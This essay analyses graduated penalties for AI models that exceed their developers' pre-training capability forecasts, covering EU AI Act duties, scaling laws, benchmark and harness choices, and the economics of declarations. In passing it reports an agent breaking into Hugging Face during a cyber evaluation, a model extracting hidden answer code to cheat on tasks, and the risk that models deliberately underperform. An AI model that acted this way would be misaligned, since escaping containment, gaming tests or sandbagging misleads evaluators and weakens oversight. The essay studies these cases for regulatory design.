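# Graduated penalties for AI models that exceed their developers' capability forecasts

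## Capability forecasts and what the law asks of them today

A capability forecast is an AI developer's estimate, made before a model exists, of how well that model will perform. Developers need these forecasts to decide whether a large training run (the computation, often months long, in which a model learns from data) is worth its cost. A regulator could also use them as the basis for a graduated penalty. The developer would state in advance how capable the planned model will be, then pay a sum that grows with the amount by which the finished model exceeds that forecast. No government appears to have adopted such a rule, and no detailed proposal for one seems to have been published, so most of the analysis has to draw on the economics of law enforcement, the statistics of forecasting and comparable rules in other fields. European Union law already calls for some forecasts from AI developers,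 though none works quite like this.

### Why a regulator would ask before training

A test result usually triggers extra duties, and a developer can only run the test once the model exists. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer completes a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market and reports the outcome to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. This does less to address risks before release, when the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are already on the developer's servers. A thief could copy them, and the developer's own staff can already use the model. Strong security takes a long time to build, so a developer that discovers it needs better security only when it tests the model won't have that security ready in time.

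Testing can itself cause harm. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, the break-in happened during a cyber evaluation. A forecast might have led to tighter containment, but a duty that starts when the evaluation ends could not have helped prevent the break-in.

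The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests. Signatories of the Code also run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they set by time, computing effort or stage of training, and they choose which attackers to defend against based on the "current and expected capabilities" of their models. Expected capabilities are a forecast, so it still matters who makes it and how carefully.

### Scaling laws, benchmarks and risk tiers

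What makes forecasting possible at all is a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. A developer trains a series of small models, records how their error falls as the amount of computation rises, fits a curve and extends it to the large model. A common form is

$$E(C) = E_{\min} + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), $E_{\min}$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ come from the small runs. Each doubling of compute multiplies the removable part of the error by $2^{-b}$. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count it as an advantage of compute that a developer can estimate it before development starts, and they call it the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before deployment. They also warn that the link between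 pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Newer systems gain ability from computation spent while answering, from synthetic data and from self-play, and a curve fitted only to pre-training compute leaves all of that out. They add that a year earlier their own recommendations would probably have been different.

Scaling laws usually forecast how well a model will predict text, which regulators don't care about for its own sake. A more useful measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the percentage of a few hundred programming problems that a model solves. Predicting a benchmark score from a scaling law is a separate step with its own error. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes fitting scaling laws directly to capability. It applies principal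 components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few numbers, to results on existing benchmarks to obtain a compact measure of capability. Benchmark scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing time, so two teams can test the same model and report different results.

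A risk tier is a level of capability at which a developer takes on additional duties, such as protecting the model's weights against better-equipped attackers. Signatories to the European Commission's Code write their own tiers. They must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also describe in advance, in general terms, which safeguards each tier would require. Because duties increase sharply at each tier's threshold, two forecasts a single test point apart can imply very different compliance costs if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

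### Declared capability, miss and understatement

Suppose a benchmark runs from 0 to 100 points and a risk tier begins at 58. (The figures here and in the next few paragraphs are invented.) Before training, the developer's staff estimate that the planned model is as likely to score above 60 as below it. This median estimate of 60 is the honest forecast. The developer wants to avoid the tier's extra legal duties, such as audits or security measures, so it tells the regulator 55. That figure is the declared capability, and the 5-point gap between it and the honest forecast is the understatement.

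The finished model scores 68. The miss is the measured capability minus the declared capability, here 68 − 55 = 13 points, and it splits into two parts:

miss = (measured − honest forecast) + (honest forecast − declared) = 8 + 5

If the developer had declared the 60 it really expected, its forecast would still have been 8 too low. The regulator sees the declared 55 and the actual 68, but would need access to internal documents to see the 60.

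Under these definitions, half of the expected outcomes lie above an honest forecast, so an honest developer should expect to exceed its forecast about half of the time. A positive miss alone is therefore not a sign of misconduct. Models also sometimes fall short of their forecasts, in which case the miss is negative and the developer would owe no penalty.

### Three causes, one number

A model can exceed its developer's forecast even when the developer declared that forecast honestly. If three developers each declare 60 and their models all score 70, one may have understated its real forecast, another may have forecast well and been surprised, and the third may have forecast badly when better evidence was within reach.

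| Cause of the miss | What a careful team would have forecast | Developer's own forecast | Declared | Measured | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Careless forecasting | 69 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Deliberate understatement | 69 | 69 | 60 | 70 | 10 |

A developer whose model exceeds its declared forecast of 60 may have been unlucky, careless or deliberately understating. The unlucky developer ran its small-scale experiments and drew the curve properly, but a new training method worked better than anything in its records. The careless one skipped the experiments, or reused a curve from an older generation of models, and believed the resulting forecast. The understating one had 69 in its internal planning papers and declared 60. The regulator cannot distinguish these cases using only the declaration and the test, and a real miss will often mix all three.

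Further evidence could come from internal records of the developer's forecasts, the experiments behind them, and the budget that management approved based on them. Results from several of its models could also help. If the developer's forecasts are honest and its misses are independent, the chance that its models exceed its declarations three times in a row is one in eight, and the chance of six times in a row is one in 64. A long run of such misses would therefore suggest carelessness or understatement, but would not show which.

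But such a record would take years to build. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its duties for the most advanced models. If each provider trained two such models a year, the regulator would collect 10 to 30 declarations annually, two from each. Forecast misses would probably not be independent either, because a technique that spread through the industry in one year would raise every firm's results at once.

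### The forecast in the EU's Code of Practice

The closest thing to a forecasting duty now in force is Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), of the Code. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, that X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta has not signed.

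Under the measure, a signatory estimates, separately for each systemic risk for which it has defined tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. (Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models.) The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. The signatory must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It includes the estimate in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Once a model is on the market, the signatory reviews the framework at least every twelve months. It also promises "best efforts" to collect information for the estimates by monitoring models in use.

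This estimate differs from a declared capability in three ways. The signatory forecasts a date for the company as a whole, while a declaration would give a score for one planned model. The measure does not provide for comparing the estimate with what happened. And under a recital in the European Commission's Code, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change", which makes it hard to treat an estimate as a commitment.

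A forecast of a date is also harder to prove wrong. If a signatory estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by the end of June and a 60% chance by the end of December, and its model reaches the tier in May, the early arrival is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, because the signatory gave it a one-in-five chance. If the signatory had declared a score instead, the amount by which the model exceeded it could at least be measured.

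The signatories discussed the forecasting measure with the AI Office on 27 March 2026, at the third meeting of a taskforce set up for the Code. Participants considered combining different companies' anonymized forecasts into an industry-wide view, according to a report by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, titled *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Signatories wanted to know what the forecasts would mean for compliance.

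Pooling capability forecasts anonymously is sensible because, if regulators could later hold a low estimate against the company that made it, each company would have reason to widen its ranges until no outcome could contradict them. Anonymity removes that fear and probably yields more candid estimates. It also prevents regulators from showing that a particular company's forecast was wrong, so the pooled forecasts can help anticipate capabilities but can't be the basis for a penalty.

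The AI Office was to return to the subject, but no follow-up appears to be public. The taskforce met again on 17 July 2026, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists the topics as the monitoring of models in use, clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors do, and copyright. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets in detail another part of the Code, the commitment on who inside a company answers for risk, and includes a checklist. Signatories seem to have no comparable guidance on forecasts.

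### The duty to notify before training ends

The AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they signed the Code, imposes a different forecasting duty, based on training compute. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of compute). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will.

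The second half of that condition brings the duty forward, because companies allocate computing resources well before a training run begins and so can know early that they will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should therefore estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, they should notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and explaining how they estimated it. If it doesn't, they should track actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, including any later training they do themselves, and notify the Commission if the total reaches or is expected to reach the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.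 Erben and colleagues propose requiring notification when a company commits resources to pre-training, and think the law needs to be clearer about how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold.

Compute is much easier to declare than capability, which depends partly on luck. The developer controls how much compute it uses, so a large overshoot mostly results from a decision to train for longer, and the Commission allows a 30% error margin on the estimate. Erben and colleagues note that compute providers might also be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information.

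EU law lets providers use capability forecasts to contest a model's classification as a systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because it will not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof. The extra duties for systemic-risk models apply while the European Commission decides, and end if it accepts the argument. The Commission expects supporting information about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including "forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". A provider can file these forecasts before the model is finished.

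A developer can already escape obligations by giving a public authority a low enough predicted test score, so it has a reason to understate the prediction. The developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and the Commission may then withdraw the exemption. A model that turned out far stronger than forecast would presumably meet one of these conditions, whatever caused the error. The developer would lose the exemption whether the error was honest or deliberate, but would not be penalized for the forecast itself.

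### No known penalty for a wrong forecast

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million under the AI Act (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two grounds for a fine are relevant to capability forecasts. A provider may be fined for failing to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider may also be fined for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first such requests on 29 August 2026, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and on summaries of training data.

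Neither ground covers a forecast that the developer believed but that proved wrong. Unlike a statement of how much compute a company has used, a forecast is false when it is made only if the developer does not believe it. A deliberately understated forecast, given in answer to a formal request, might therefore count as misleading, though the Commission would need evidence of what the developer expected. California's law on frontier AI makes a similar distinction, with an exception for statements made in good faith.

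EU law on AI models does not seem to penalize a developer for a capability forecast that proved too low. No such penalty is known in other jurisdictions either, though the rules outside Europe are scattered and a less visible clause could exist.

A legislator who wanted such a penalty could treat the three developers in the table in one of three ways. Strict liability penalizes every miss, however careful the developer was, so all three would pay the same. Fault-based liability penalizes a miss only if the forecast was dishonest or careless. This spares the unlucky developer but requires the regulator to investigate what happened inside the company. A tolerance band exempts misses within a set margin above the declared capability. All three developers would pay if the margin were 8 points, and none would if it were 12.

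## Measuring how far a model exceeds its declared capability

A margin of 8 or 12 points can sort the three developers only if everyone accepts that their models scored 70. But a score depends on the test, the scale, the date of testing, and the amount of elicitation. Some of these choices can move the result by 30 points or more, so a developer and a regulator could agree on the declaration and still disagree about whether the model exceeded it.

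### Choosing the test

Regulators care about abilities such as breaking into computer networks or speeding up AI research, but a test only samples them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind AI evaluations, including the assumption that a model failing the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task they stand for. If that assumption is wrong, a model can match its declared score and still be far more dangerous than its developer forecast.

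Which gains count also depends on the choice of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A model could therefore easily exceed its declared capability on coding problems that software can check, but not exceed it at all on tasks that call for judgment.

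A few tasks can change how far a model appears to exceed its declared capability. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on all of its roughly 230 tasks, and at 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% or so that are public. If Anthropic had declared 6 hours (an invented figure), the model would have doubled the declared figure on the full set and exceeded it by a fifth on the private one. The gap came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result just shows how far a few tasks can move an estimate. A declaration therefore has to specify the exact set of tasks, preferably a private one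 that the developer cannot train on.

### Percentage points, log-odds and doublings

The simplest way to express a miss is in percentage points. Increases from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both 10 points, but the first removes a fifth of the model's failures and the second removes ten of every eleven. Measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the second increase is about six times as large as the first.

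A miss can also be a number of doublings of the time horizon. METR links the horizon to success rates with the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is a slope that METR fits for each model. A low $\beta$ means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. If every task on a test has the same length and the slope stays the same, it follows that a gain in log-odds equals that gain divided by $\beta \ln 2$ in doublings. The three models below are invented.

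| Model | Declared | Measured | Slope β | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 1.0 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 90% | 96% | 1.0 | 6 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| C | 70% | 80% | 0.5 | 10 | 0.54 | 1.6 |

Model A has the largest forecast miss in percentage points, Model B in log-odds, and Model C in doublings. If the regulator fined only the largest miss of the year, the choice of scale alone would determine which developer paid.

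None of the scales suits every test. Log-odds become erratic near the top of a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, solving one more problem adds 0.008 to the log-odds of a model that has solved 250 and 0.70 to those of a model that has solved 498. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. Log-odds can also only be calculated from a success rate, which some tests don't produce. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, sets the human baseline at 1, and the best model of 2025 scored 1.13, which can't be a success rate because it is above 1.

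Doublings avoid the ceiling in principle, but they depend on knowing how long tasks take people. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January test suite and estimated the rest. In its March review, it found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%, or about 0.6 doublings. If the declared score is well below the ceiling, percentage points on one named test are probably the best measure for a penalty, because anyone can check the subtraction.

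### One model, very different scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its messages). It offered a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens (small chunks of text). The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% for the best public harness known to use the same model. Top harnesses typically allow more computing time and include prompts written for the benchmark.

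They then forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% for models in the simple harness and 87% for models in the best ones. If both forecasts had been exactly right, a regulator that tested with the best harness would have recorded a 33-point miss for a developer that declared 54%, even though the developer's forecast was correct. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because fewer people had worked on eliciting good scores there. A regulator therefore can't correct for elicitation by adding the same allowance to every result.

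ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks built on unfamiliar puzzles, found an even wider gap when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If the developer had declared a hypothetical 60%, the model would have exceeded it by 2.7 points with the Standard harness and 39.9 points with the Provider Adapter.

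With the Standard harness, Astra's score also depended on the reasoning setting. It was 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. It plans to publish both scores with labels, because they are easy to confuse without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this confusion. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

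A specialized harness doesn't always help. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose harnesses. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat METR's harness 50.7% of the time and Codex did so 14.5% of the time. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. Results probably differ between harnesses when the weaker one leaves out something the model relies on, such as its earlier reasoning, and become similar once both are competent.

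Testers must also decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of the three figures robust. If a developer had declared 10 hours, the model would have exceeded that forecast by about 0.2, 2.8 or at least 4.7 doublings, depending on the scoring method.

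Under METR's usual rule, a model that cheated more often would score lower, so its developer would owe a smaller penalty. METR believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often models cheat, so a better rule might be to repair the flawed task and rerun it.

### When to measure

A model can improve after its training ends if developers fine-tune it further (train it on a smaller, more specific set of data) or find better ways to run it. Without retraining GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI raised its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarizing long histories instead of cutting them off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

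Measuring capability at the end of training gives the closest match to what the developer forecast, and it covers models that are never released. METR's investigation of Anthropic found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A penalty imposed only at release would not yet have applied to them, and a developer facing a large penalty could keep a model in-house for longer. The drawbacks are that the tools around a newly trained model are often still poor, and that further fine-tuning makes it unclear when training ended.

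Release is easier to date, and outsiders can check the finished product. A later date, say six months after release, would capture more of what users eventually get out of the model. It would also penalize the developer for techniques that nobody had at the time of the forecast, including some that other companies invented. The gap between forecast and measured capability would tend to grow the longer the regulator waited.

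Measuring capability a short fixed period after the main training run, perhaps 60 days, seems the best compromise, whether or not the developer releases the model. This leaves time for a proper test, which takes METR at least one to two weeks. Substantial further training after that date could require a new declaration.

### When the test runs out

If a developer declares 90% on a test, the model can exceed that forecast by at most 10 points, however capable it is. Scores on several tests are already at or near 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more favorable harness, and 100% on ExploitBench. In late July, OpenAI's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had been 7.8%, so a developer choosing a test before a training run that summer could reasonably have thought ARC-AGI-3 had plenty of room for higher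 scores.

Time horizons have the same problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that a test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes some tasks the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

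A declaration could deal with this by naming a harder reserve test in advance, with its own declared score. The regulator would switch to it if the model scored above, say, 90% on the main test. If the reserve were chosen after the results were in, the developer and the regulator could each argue for the test that favoured their side.

### The incentive to test weakly

If the penalty grows with the amount by which a model exceeds its forecast, the developer saves money on every point that a tester fails to elicit. The developer could lower the score without falsifying anything, by choosing a plain harness, a small token budget or a low reasoning setting and calling each of them standard practice. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the choice of harness would have changed the score by 29 points.

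At present, developers often have reason to seek high scores, because these help sell models. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 because its models were scoring puzzlingly low, and then published the settings that raised the score. If the higher score had cost it money, OpenAI would have had good reason not to publish those settings.

Some evidence suggests that developers report awkward results anyway. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 62%, but the best score reached 82%. Many respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these could bring more scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks they overestimated that reluctance. This is weak reassurance, though, because a penalty would deter reporting more than scrutiny does.

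Outside testers would remove the motive if the developer couldn't choose or overrule them. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its unfiltered reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness, but its communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. That review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, but METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

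However, an independent tester doesn't necessarily know how to get a high score from a model. On the official harness of ARC Prize, an outside tester, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third of what OpenAI got on the same public games. Under a penalty, the people who know best how to get a high score would have the most reason not to explain it.

An agreed minimum of elicitation addresses this more directly, and METR's procedure would make a reasonable template. METR tries harnesses on a small development set and fixes spurious failures, then runs six attempts at each task in a separate test set. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and the team checks whether the model had enough tokens. A regulator could also require the tester to try every setting the developer offers customers or uses itself. Those settings are unlikely to be deliberately weak, because a company wants its own products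 to work well.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify their claim that they have adequately elicited a model's abilities, and outside experts to review the justification. They doubt that anyone can currently justify this for a model acting on its own, partly because the model might deliberately underperform. A penalty can work without this justification, as long as the declaration and the test assume the same elicitation. If neither reaches the model's true limit, though, the duties attached to a score may be too light.

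Correcting scores later would catch some of what remains. If a developer knew of a better setup at the measurement date and didn't disclose it, the regulator could rescore the model and raise the penalty. If somebody invented the setup afterwards, the higher score might justify new safety duties but not a larger penalty. Corrections can be large. In the Epoch AI survey, the best result on OSWorld, a computer-use test, went from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which doubled the gap between the result and the median forecast of 60%. Corrections can also lower scores. When METR fixed a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%. The rule would therefore need refunds as well as extra charges, and a deadline after which the score is final.

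### What a declaration must specify

A declaration that two testers could apply might read like this, with invented details:

> The model from this training run will solve 60% of the tasks in version 2 of the named test, averaged over six attempts per task, 60 days after the run ends. Each attempt may use up to 10 million tokens. The tester will use the permitted harness and reasoning setting that score highest on the practice tasks. The permitted settings include every setting the developer uses itself or sells. If the model cheats, the tester will void the attempt, repair the task and run the attempt again.

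It would also name the tester, the reserve test and the deadline for corrections. The harness is the hardest part to fix in advance, because one named before training may be obsolete by the time the model is ready. Committing to a selection procedure instead avoids this, but two testers could still pick different harnesses. The regulator could have the tester record the full setup, so that anyone checking the score repeats it exactly.

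METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizons, but that choice can't make two testers' scores differ if they use the same tasks. Their scores would differ mostly because a model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. With 500 tasks, six attempts at each and a 60% success rate, this random variation gives each tester's average a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 percentage points, if the attempts are independent. The two testers' scores would typically differ by about one point.

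## How a penalty changes what a developer declares

Even when the test, the tester and the date are fixed, the developer still chooses what number to declare. A higher number brings heavier duties but makes a penalty less likely. A developer that minimizes its costs will therefore rarely declare its honest forecast. The costs of the duties and the penalty determine how far the declared number is from that forecast, and in which direction.

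### The example

Suppose a developer honestly forecasts that its planned model will score 60 on a test scored from 0 to 100. Its forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 points, loosely based on how far past forecasts have missed, so it expects about a two-thirds chance of a score between 48 and 72. Each point it declares brings obligations that cost $1 million. If the model exceeds the declaration, the developer pays $4 million for each point of excess, and if the model falls short, it pays nothing extra. The dollar figures are invented, and their effects are calculated, since no study seems to have measured how AI developers respond to a penalty like this.

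The example assumes that obligations stay tied to the declared score. If the regulator raised them to match the measured score, a low declaration would only delay the added obligations, and the $1 million would be what the developer saves during the delay.

Write $d$ for the declared score, $m$ for the measured score, $c$ for the cost of obligations per declared point and $p$ for the penalty per point of excess. The developer's expected cost is

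$$K(d) = c\,d + p\,E[(m-d)^+]$$

where $(m-d)^+$ is the excess, counted as zero when the model falls short, and $E$ is the average over all the outcomes the developer expects.

Now let the developer raise its declaration slightly. Each extra point costs $c$ for certain. It saves $p$, but only if the model would have exceeded the declaration anyway. The cost therefore changes at the rate

$$K'(d) = c - p\,P(m>d)$$

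where $P(m>d)$ is the chance that the model exceeds the declaration. As long as this rate is negative, declaring more saves money. The developer stops when it reaches zero:

$$P(m>d^*) = \frac{c}{p}$$

With $c$ at $1 million and $p$ at $4 million, the developer declares the score its model has a one-in-four chance of exceeding, which is the 75th percentile of its forecast. If the forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, that score is 60 + 0.674 × 12, or about 68 points.

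| Declared score | Chance of exceeding it | Obligations | Expected penalty | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | $50.0M | $45.4M | $95.4M |
| 60 | 50% | $60.0M | $19.1M | $79.1M |
| 68 | 25% | $68.0M | $7.3M | $75.3M |
| 80 | 5% | $80.0M | $1.0M | $81.0M |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. Declaring 60 instead of 68 costs the developer only about $4 million more, so a modest outside motive, such as wanting to impress investors or to avoid attention, could move the declaration by several points.

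Wind farms already face this calculation when they sell power on Nord Pool, the Scandinavian electricity exchange. A producer commits a day ahead to an amount of power for each hour, then pays one unit cost for producing more than that and another for producing less. *Wind Energy* (2013) gives the offer that maximizes expected revenue as a percentile of the producer's forecast, set by the ratio of the two unit costs. In the AI example, each point declared too low costs $3 million net (the $4 million penalty minus $1 million saved on obligations) and each point too high costs $1 million, so the same formula gives 3/(3 + 1), or the 75th percentile.

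*Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) uses the same solution and assumes that producers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average revenue. That assumption is doubtful for a small AI company that one large penalty could bankrupt. To be safe, such a company would declare more than 68.

### Which price the regulator controls

If the penalty were $10 million per point, the developer in the example would declare about 75. At $2 million it would declare 60, its honest forecast, and at $1.25 million about 50. At $1 million or less, the penalty never outweighs the obligations, so the developer would do best to declare as little as possible. At $0.8 million, for example, declaring zero would cost about $48 million on average, while declaring 60 would cost about $64 million.

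A developer's honest forecast is its cheapest declaration only when the penalty is exactly twice the cost of obligations. The regulator sets the penalty, but the cost of obligations differs between companies, and each company knows its own cost best. For example, two developers might both expect a score of 60 and face the $4 million penalty. If one already has strong security and pays only $0.5 million per declared point, it would declare about 74. If the other has to build its security from nothing, at $3 million per point, it would declare about 52.

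The regulator can't work out a developer's honest forecast from its declaration without also knowing the forecast's spread. A declared 68 corresponds to an honest forecast of 60 if the spread is 12 points, but to about 65 if the spread is 4.

A regulator may not want the honest forecast, because half of all models would exceed it and their developers would have prepared too little. If each point of capability that nobody prepared for does $4 million of harm and each point of preparation costs $1 million, then 68 is also the best level for society to prepare for, because society faces the same trade-off as the developer.

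### A Soviet precedent

Soviet planners tried a similar scheme in 1971. Factory managers had been pressing for low output targets because these were easier to meet, much as an AI developer would press for light obligations. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes the reform, which let each factory choose its own target and paid a larger bonus for a higher one. Each unit produced above the target added less to the bonus than a unit promised in advance, and each unit of shortfall reduced the bonus by more than a promised unit added. Official standards set both differences at 30% or more.

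Weitzman showed that a manager who maximizes the expected bonus picks a target at a percentile that depends only on the three rates. If the rates are evenly spaced, the manager chooses the median. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice.

The scheme seems to have worked badly. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames its failure on the ratchet effect, in which planners could use this year's output to set next year's terms. Weitzman had expected the reform to weaken this effect by fixing the terms for longer, but not to eliminate it. If an AI regulator responded to one strong model by setting tougher terms for the next, developers would have a reason to keep both their declarations and their scores low.

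Weitzman also considered factories that could work harder to avoid a shortfall. If the extra effort costs less than the penalty, the factory makes the effort, and the cost of that effort replaces the penalty in the formula. An AI developer can do the opposite and lower its score by stopping training early. If this loses $2 million in sales for each point forgone, the developer would never pay the $4 million penalty. It would declare 60, as if the penalty were $2 million, and stop training if the model was about to exceed that.

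Weak testing is a cheaper way to lower a score, and it leaves the model just as capable. If the developer could hide up to 20 points for $0.5 million each, it would declare about 51 instead of 68. Hiding 20 points is plausible, because the choice of harness changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29. A higher penalty would raise the declaration somewhat, but it would still be well below what the developer would declare with a sound test. Spending money on better testing would probably help more than raising the penalty.

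### Other shapes of penalty

The developer declares a percentile because every point of excess adds the same penalty. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, set out the general result that the shape of a penalty determines which feature of a forecaster's expectations is best to report. If the penalty grows with the square of the error in either direction, the best report is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, the best report is the median when both directions are penalized equally, and some other percentile when one is penalized more heavily. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, used this last case to develop a statistical method that estimates percentiles by minimizing a sum of unevenly weighted errors.

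Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price to show that an error measure can favor a constant forecast over an informed one. A statistician who knew the true process forecast its mean each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05 and an optimist always forecast 5. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 versus 0.97. When each error was divided by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average, 0.87 versus the statistician's 0.97. An AI penalty based on the error as a percentage of the declared score would likewise favor high declarations.

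Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either the penalty or which feature to report, with a penalty chosen to suit that feature. In the example, the rule could ask each developer for the score its model has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. A developer that declared 68 would then be answering truthfully. But Gneiting shows that no penalty on a single forecast can reliably elicit the average of the worst outcomes, so a regulator couldn't use such a penalty to learn a model's average capability in the top 5% of cases.

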